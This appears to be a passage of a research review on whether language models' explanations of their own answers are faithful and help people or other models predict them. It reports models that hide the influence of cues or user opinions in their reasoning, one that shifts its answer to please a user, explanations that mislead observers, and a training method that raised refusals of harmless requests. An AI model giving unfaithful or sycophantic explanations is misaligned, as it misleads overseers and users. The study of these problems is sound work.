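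Yang and colleagues write that their approach "guarantees behavioral (functional) faithfulness", but the observer was wrong about nearly a quarter of the StarCraft actions. A useful comparison would be to give GPT-4o the generator's predicted action without the reasons. If its accuracy stayed the same, the reasons would not be contributing to it.

### Explaining choices that have no right answer

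A model cannot reliably predict decisions just by finding the best answer if the decision-makers often choose something else. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict how people choose between gambles. In one problem, people could take $27 for sure or a gamble with a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. The gamble is worth $31.70 on average, but some people prefer the certain $27.

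The model writes out its reasoning and then predicts what share of people will choose each option. Its main reward is one minus the size of its error:

$$R = 1 - |o_B - p_B|$$

Here o_B is the predicted share of people choosing option B, and p_B is the actual share. If 71% of people take the gamble, a model that predicts everyone will take it scores 0.71, and one that predicts 71% scores 1.

After training on 13,102 problems, the model had an average squared error of 0.0148 on new ones. The same model trained to predict without writing an explanation had an error of 0.0144, which is not significantly different. Writing explanations therefore did not improve the model's predictions or noticeably harm them.

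The reasoning depended on who was choosing. Training on human choices made it refer more often to psychological factors and cognitive biases. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the human choices with those of a program that always maximizes expected value, the reasoning changed to match. A Frogger generator can't adapt to the agent in this way. But Zhu and colleagues' model both wrote the reasoning and made the prediction, so the reward doesn't show whether another reader could use the reasoning to predict people's choices.

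### Training for usefulness to people

In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) had people answer yes-or-no quiz questions, read a language model's rationale and answer again. The researchers counted a rationale as useful if it turned a wrong answer into a right one, and as not useful if the second answer was wrong. If both answers were right, they couldn't tell whether the rationale had helped.

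GEN-U is an automatic reward based on the finding that useful rationales also helped people answer related questions, while those that were not useful often made people worse at them. A small language model answers several related questions with and without the rationale. A question scores −1 if the answer with the rationale is wrong, 1 if the rationale corrects a wrong answer, and 0 if the answer is right both with and without it. The rationale's reward is the most common score.

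| | Before training with GEN-U | After |
|---|---|---|
| Useful to people | 15.06% | 17.01% |
| Not useful | 44.10% | 40.20% |
| Model's own accuracy on the questions | 67.03% | 65.06% |

The gains are small, and GPT-3, a much larger model without this training, did better, with 20.30% of its explanations useful and 25.76% not useful. The reward may be part of the problem, because its association with usefulness to people was only 0.227 on a scale where 1 is perfect, though two simpler measures scored only about 0.04. Anyone who trains a generator with a model in place of human readers faces the same risk that the model's scores may not match what helps people.

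Joshi and colleagues wanted people to reach the correct answer, so their reward wouldn't favour a rationale that helped people foresee a model's mistakes. But their use of related questions improves on asking about the same decision, and researchers can combine it with rewards for predicting what an agent actually does.

### Rewarding predictions about altered situations

This combination is easiest when the agent is a language model, because researchers can alter a question, run the agent again and record its new answer. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used such answers to train the reasoning that a model writes before it responds. A second language model, g, reads the original question x, the reasoning r and the answer y, and then predicts the first model's answer to an altered question x′. The reasoning counts as faithful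 if the prediction matches the actual answer y′:

$$F = \mathbb{1}\big[g(x, r, y, x') = y'\big]$$

In one version, the original question contains a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, and the altered question leaves it out. For the observer to predict correctly, the reasoning has to mention the cue's influence if it changed the model's answer, and must not attribute the answer to the cue if it didn't. The model can still defer to professors as long as this is clear from its reasoning.

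One question was whether it was wrong for a woman to eat her husband's last doughnut, and the user suggested that it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed without mentioning the user's opinion. After training, it gave reasons for thinking she was wrong and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective," so a reader can tell that the model would have answered differently without the user's suggestion. On a set of logic questions, training raised the share of cue-driven answers that the observer caught from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

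The second version used more general changes, such as asking which item is least likely instead of most likely. The gains were much smaller, about two points. On two of the four sets of questions, the observer improved even without reading the reasoning, because the model's answers had become more consistent. The reasoning became more informative only on the other two sets.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models used as observers can make predictions without using the explanations. Hase and Potts guard against this by comparing each prediction with one made without the reasoning. In the second version, they also keep altered questions on which the observer and the trained model disagree about the correct answer, so that the observer can't predict the model's answer by giving its own.

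Having the model rewrite its unfaithful reasoning and learn from the successful rewrites was more efficient than reinforcement learning alone, which took about five times as long to reach the same score. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the reasoning from 137 words to 187. Rewriting kept it at about the original length, which would matter to human readers.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler reward that needs no observer. The researchers insert a word into a question and check whether the model's decision changes. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model's answer is that this was to be helpful. If Jordan "secretly" stays late, its answer is that this was to take credit. The explanation gets a reward of 1 if it mentions an inserted word that changed the decision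 or leaves out one that didn't.

Before training, whether an explanation mentioned an insertion had almost no correlation with the insertion's real influence on the decision. After training, the correlation reached 0.664 when the insertion was a user's opinion. Cheah and colleagues also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models became much better at this, but their explanations still failed to mention the insertions that had changed their decisions, so recognizing an influence and disclosing it seem to need separate training.

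The rewards in Cheah and colleagues' study came from decisions that the models had made before training. Training may then have changed what a model would decide in some of those cases. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement could come from the models' decisions shifting towards the earlier ones instead of explanations becoming more accurate. The same risk arises whenever the agent and the generator are the same model, because training the explanations can change the behaviour they describe.

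### Teaching a model to describe its general behaviour

An explanation of a whole policy could help people predict many decisions at once. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked a language model for short rules describing how it handles certain kinds of request, such as those involving discrimination. Before training, the model wrote that it would refuse to produce stereotypes, but it complied when asked to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. The researchers rewarded rules that matched the model's actual responses.

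In one test, Google's Gemini used the rules to predict whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests. The original rules made Gemini's predictions slightly worse (a normalized simulatability gain of −0.09), while the trained rules removed about four-fifths of its errors (a gain of 0.81). In another test, Gemini used the rules to write requests that the model should refuse. The model refused 36% of them before training and 92% afterwards.

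At first, the rules often amounted to "be safe", which is hard to contradict but predicts little. Pres and colleagues therefore required each rule to specify what the model would and wouldn't write, and under what conditions. They also used judges with conflicting ethical views, who were likely to disagree about whether a response fitted a vague rule. The training questions had to include both requests the model refused and requests it accepted. A second model rarely refused anything, so its rules had almost no refusals to describe.

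The same method can change the behaviour to fit the rule. This cut the success rate of attempts to elicit harmful answers from 15% to 0.5%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. It left the simulatability gain at −0.29 because the rules were still vague. In Frogger, this would mean retraining the frog to avoid cars so that "I moved right to avoid the car" became true.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report how heavily they weigh different factors in their decisions. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version on the choices of 100 imaginary characters. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats according to random weights for features such as ceiling height. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights. The weights that the models reported still correlated with those that guided their choices, at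 0.54 and 0.50. After the models were trained on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half were 0.74 and 0.75. The models could not have achieved this through common sense, because random weights are as likely to favour low ceilings as high ones.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that the models may be recalling learned facts about their preferences, without any access to the process that makes the decision. An accurate report is useful for predicting the model either way. But where the report comes from could matter if further training changed the model's choices without changing its stored description of them.

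Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that prolonged training on choices alone could produce accurate reports in a similar task. Models with accurate reports used more similar parts of the network for choosing and reporting than other models did. Researchers might therefore be able to tell whether a model's reports are faithful without already knowing the right answer, although the evidence so far comes from one restricted setting.

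For a language-model agent, the best starting point for a generator may be a copy of the agent. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to explain a fixed target model, including by predicting whether removing a hint from a question would change the target's answer. A copy of the target generally explained it better than other models did, including more capable ones.

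### What carried over to new cases

| Training | Improved | Improved little or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Hase and Potts: cues that favour an answer | New cues of this kind, other sets of questions | Cues against an answer (score of 53% before, 57% after), general changes to questions |
| Cheah and colleagues: inserted words or user opinions | Other sets of questions (correlation up to 0.691) | Training on words, testing on opinions (0.178 in one model), and the reverse |
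| Pres and colleagues: 8 categories of request | Rules for 2 new categories | Not tested on deliberately adversarial requests |
| Plunkett and colleagues: 50 characters' weights | 50 other characters, the models' own preferences | Not tested beyond choices of this kind |

The most encouraging result is that the models got better at reporting their own preferences. *Can LLMs Introspect?* reports that the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70, although the researchers had not trained those preferences into the models. Otherwise, training mostly carried over to new examples of the same kind of influence. It carried over much less well to different kinds, even from cues that support an answer to cues that count against one.

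Developers therefore need some idea of which influences to vary during training. For the frog that always hops right in the two leftmost columns, the generator would need examples with the frog in other columns as well as examples with cars added and removed.

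## Do language models' explanations of their own answers help people predict them?

Ordinary language models will explain their answers on request, without this special training. The same network produces both the answer and the explanation, so the explanation could contain information about how the model decides. The Frogger generator could add no information about the frog's policy, because it received only the board and the move.

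Language models' explanations of their own answers may not help people predict those answers because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the models learned to explain by imitating people's explanations of human decisions. In the largest recent test, explanations helped other language models predict the answers. The evidence that they help people is much weaker. In a study with 28 participants, prediction accuracy rose by only two points.

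### Two early tests

In 2023, Chen and colleagues had people read explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and predict how the model would answer related questions. In one example, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because the sandwich contains bacon and people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite.

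On yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, people's inferences matched the models' answers about 80% of the time. The researchers considered this low, since they had counted only the questions that people thought the explanation settled. To check that their test could detect bad explanations, they made models argue for the opposite of the answer each had chosen, and the share of matches fell from 83% to 38%. They didn't measure how often people would have predicted the models' answers without explanations, just by assuming that the model would answer correctly.

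Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how factually correct and coherent each explanation was. These ratings had almost no correlation with how well people's inferences matched the model's answers (0.012, where 1 is perfect). The raters agreed with each other much more (0.388), so careless rating doesn't explain the result. However, each explanation had only about six usable follow-up questions, so its score was rough, which could hide a modest correlation. Chen and colleagues concluded that training models to give explanations people approve of may not make the models easier to predict.

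Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, did include a condition without explanations. They asked two small language models thousands of yes-or-no questions on 12 topics, such as hiring decisions and moral dilemmas. GPT-4 predicted the probability that a model would say yes to a new question after reading ten similar questions and the model's answers, with or without explanations. None of the explanations were for the new answer, so GPT-4 had to learn something general about the model from the examples.

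They measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the true probability of a yes, y, with the predicted one, ŷ:

$$D = y \ln\frac{y}{\hat y} + (1-y)\ln\frac{1-y}{1-\hat y}$$

A perfect prediction scores 0. Predicting 60% when the true probability is 80% scores about 0.09, which is close to GPT-4's average error:

| What GPT-4 read with each example | Error, 3-billion-parameter model | Error, 7-billion-parameter model |
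|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| A similar question with a different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| The model's own explanation | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The words that received most attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| The most influential words, by a method called integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

No kind of explanation reliably helped, and the 7-billion-parameter model's own explanations made predictions slightly worse on average. GPT-4 could use a good explanation. When Mills and colleagues replaced the language model with a simple formula and told GPT-4 the formula's true weights, its prediction error fell from 0.54 to 0.16, though it had far more room to improve at predicting the formula than at predicting the language model.

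Ten people also spent 40 hours each making predictions for five of the topics. Overall, no kind of explanation clearly helped them either. The models' own explanations did help people predict hiring decisions, while GPT-4 predicted those equally well with and without them. For this reason, Mills and colleagues recommend their automatic test as a supplement to studies with people, not a replacement.

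### Better results with newer models

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 newer models in January 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For most questions, the model had to judge something about a person from a short description, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave. Five language models served as observers. They saw the tested model's answer for one person and predicted its answer for a similar one.

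Explanations from every one of the 18 models improved the observers' average accuracy. These five cover the range:

| Model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Gain | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 points | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 points | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 points | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 points | 35% |
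| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 points | 37% |

For the best models, explanations removed about a third of the observers' errors. Very small models gave the least helpful explanations, but above a modest size, larger models had no clear advantage. Explanations from Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, helped as much as those of any model in the study.

Mayne and colleagues' test was easier than *ALMANACS* in one respect. The observer only had to apply an explanation to a closely similar case, whereas in *ALMANACS* GPT-4 had to infer a model's general behaviour from ten examples. The gain shrank when Mayne and colleagues allowed the two descriptions to differ more.

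Part of the gain came from correcting the observers' tendency to expect a different answer too often when a description changed slightly. When the model's answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with it. The two strongest observers had less of this tendency and gained only about 5 points, while the other three gained 11 or 12. People may not have the same tendency, in which case an explanation would have less to correct.

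Observers also made better predictions from the models' written explanations than from the longer reasoning that some models produce before answering. For the Qwen models, the explanations averaged 135 words and the reasoning 722. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the important factors are harder to find in the longer text.

### Where the gains disappear

The gains varied widely by topic. Explanations removed 43% of the observers' errors on questions about diabetes but only 6% on moral dilemmas, where explanations from six of the smaller models made predictions significantly worse. Mayne and colleagues also found normalized gains of only 9% and 3% for two models on questions designed to reveal social stereotypes, such as whether a professor or a truck driver was incompetent.

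*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports no consistent gain. It tested explanations from two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, on five observers, from a small Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8. Before training, the models' explanations didn't help any of the observers. After training, they helped the weak observers but misled the strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims about what would change the model's behaviour, and these were often wrong. The paper suggests that its results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks were different.

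This is plausible because a patient's description is a short list of features, and an observer can learn what to check in the next description from an explanation that names the important ones. A moral dilemma or an open-ended request has no such list. The tests by Chen and colleagues, Mills and colleagues, and Mayne and colleagues also covered only single answers, so they don't show whether an explanation helps anyone predict what a model will do over a long task, where each action changes the situation it faces next.

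### How much comes from self-knowledge

An explanation could help an observer without containing any information that only the model could have. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question. If models have some knowledge of their own decision-making, their own explanations should help observers more than these substitutes do.

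They did, for all five families of models, but the difference was small:

| Family | Normalized gain, own explanation | Normalized gain, another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

One example shows how a model's self-knowledge can make its explanations more useful for predicting its answers. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 put most weight on how recently she had joined, and Claude on her low pay and junior position given her age and degree. For a second employee, who had a higher degree and had been at the company longer, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five observers correctly predicted both models' answers about the second employee from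 each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the explanations were swapped.

Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But by their figures, a model that knew nothing about the one being predicted provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. That model was in much the same position as the Frogger generator. Its reasons were useful because modern language models tend to judge these cases similarly, just as a human player's reasons would help someone predict a frog that plays like a person. They would be less useful for predicting a model with unusual criteria, which is the kind an overseer would most want to understand.

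### Explanations that mislead

In one moral dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. The car can continue into a concrete barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier. It explained that staying on course is generally better than swerving, and that a car should not deliberately hit pedestrians when there is an alternative. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 also objected to actively harming people in the first version but swerved in the second.

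Anyone who believed either explanation would have predicted the barrier both times. The explanations mention professions, numbers and traffic law, but nothing in them suggests that the victims' sex could matter.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. About 6% of explanations from Gemini 3 Flash and 15% from the smallest Qwen model met this definition. For most of the leading models, the share was between 6% and 9%. These figures may be too high, because the definition includes cases where all five observers would have predicted wrongly even without the explanation.

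Some of the wrong predictions are also due to chance. The models answered each question only once, and GPT-5.2 might have changed its choice in the dilemma even if asked the original question again. Mayne and colleagues estimated that this variation would limit the normalized gain to 78% for one model and 91% for another. The actual gains were about 35% for both, so most of the shortfall wasn't due to chance.

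Misleading explanations were not especially common when a person's race, sex or age changed. On questions about income, they were more common when education or occupation changed. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble explaining how they used relevant facts, rather than hiding prejudice. This is only true on average, and the dilemma with the swapped victims is an exception.

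### People gained much less

Hong and Roth tested people and language models on yes-or-no general knowledge questions. The 28 people were student volunteers, most of whom used language models frequently. In the first round, they saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. In the second round, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

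Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is a normalized gain of about 0.05:

$$\frac{0.634 - 0.614}{1 - 0.614} \approx 0.05$$

The lowest normalized gain that Mayne and colleagues found for any model's explanations was 0.11, though with different questions and model observers.

The two-point change in Hong and Roth's study is too small to establish their conclusion that explanations help people anticipate a model's behaviour. Each round had at most 700 predictions. If these were independent, the margin of error on the change would be about five points, so the true effect could be anywhere from a three-point loss to a seven-point gain. Comparing the same people across rounds could narrow that range, but predictions by the same person, or about the same original question, tend to be right or wrong together, which would widen it.

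The round with explanations also always came second, so practice alone could account for the two-point gain in accuracy. Participants' confidence in their predictions rose substantially, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, even though the predictions were hardly more accurate. Practice may have increased their confidence too.

### Why the model observers gained more

In Hong and Roth's study, the model observers seemed to benefit far more than people did. The weaker model, GPT-3.5, gained about 30 points on average, and the stronger one, GPT-4.1, gained about 15. However, people had to guess every time, while the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer.

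This difference inflates the models' gains. On one set of questions, GPT-4.1 made a prediction 59% of the time without explanations and 80% of the time with them. When it did predict, its accuracy rose only slightly, from 83% to 87%. Its overall score rose by 20.5 points, about 17 of which came from attempting more questions.

A fairer comparison gives the models half a mark for each question they declined, which is what they would have earned on average by tossing a coin. These are the approximate gains from GPT-4's explanations, the only ones that people read:

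| Observer | Gain as scored | Gain with half marks for declined questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 points | 15 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 points | 9 points |
| People | 2 points | 2 points |

The correction halves the models' gains but leaves them well above the gain for people. People also had more room to improve, since on the corrected scoring GPT-4.1 started at about 72%, compared with 61% for people. The comparison is rough because the human study used only a sample of the questions, but it suggests that the explanations contained useful information that people didn't use.

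Model observers may also rely on knowledge that they share with the model they are predicting but that people lack. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* describes a test in which language models predicted the output of text classifiers, such as one that sorts biographies by profession. As in Hase and Bansal's study, the classifier was wrong on half of the texts, so an observer who always gave the correct category would score 50%. On several sets of texts, observers scored over 70% when they knew only the category names and had seen no examples or explanations, so they must have made at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes themselves.

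The paper reports that explanations then changed the observers' predictions very little, and that telling the observers to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores. Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 1" stopped the observers from classifying the text themselves, but the best-scoring "explanation" was then one that revealed which profession each label stood for, even though this contained no information about how the classifier worked.

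People and models also differed in their individual predictions. In Hong and Roth's study, GPT-3.5 made the same prediction as people 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. GPT-4.1 matched people about 57% of the time both with and without explanations, averaged across the seven types of follow-up question. Two observers answering yes or no at random would agree 50% of the time.

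Chen and colleagues had found much closer agreement between GPT-4 and people in 2023. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two observers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.49 between GPT-4 and people, and 0.50 between one person and another. By comparison, 60% agreement is a kappa of only 0.2 if yes and no are equally common.

The difference may come from the instructions. Chen and colleagues trained people to judge whether an explanation logically implied an answer, and let them decline to answer if it didn't. Hong and Roth required a guess even when the explanation didn't imply an answer. A model may agree with people about what an explanation implies but still guess differently when the explanation doesn't settle the answer. Chatbot users aren't trained to judge logical implication, so Hong and Roth's test is probably closer to ordinary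 use.

### What made an explanation useful

Participants in Hong and Roth's study wrote down how they had made each prediction. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. For example, one explanation mentioned a national program that gives free or cheaper lunches to eligible students. A participant used this to predict the model's answer to a question about whether few students are guaranteed lunch at school. Before reading explanations, participants had often assumed that the model would repeat its first answer.

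For some questions, people could predict the model's answer well from that assumption alone. When the follow-up changed only a word, such as "all" to "some", they were right 82% of the time without an explanation and 84% with one. Participants wrote that the explanation agreed with what they already thought.

Explanations often failed when the follow-up changed a condition that the first answer had depended on. GPT-4 said that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley because they have the wrong shape and weight, the game would damage them, and they are awards for acting. The follow-up question supposed that someone had modified the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. This removes one of the reasons, but readers can't tell from the explanation whether the others would be enough for a "no". On questions of this type, people were right 36%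 of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Some explanations, which Hong and Roth describe as persuasive without being diagnostic, made people abandon a correct prediction. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that the model would judge police work dangerous. The comparison sounded relevant, and the participant couldn't tell from the wording that it did not determine the model's next answer.

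More fluent explanations did not reliably help an observer predict a model's answers in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. Hong and Roth took the parts of a text that had most influenced the model's answer and presented them to the observer, GPT-5-mini, either in a fixed template or in fluent prose written by a language model. Templates that presented whole influential sentences were substantially more helpful, and Hong and Roth conclude that the information in an explanation mattered more than its fluency.
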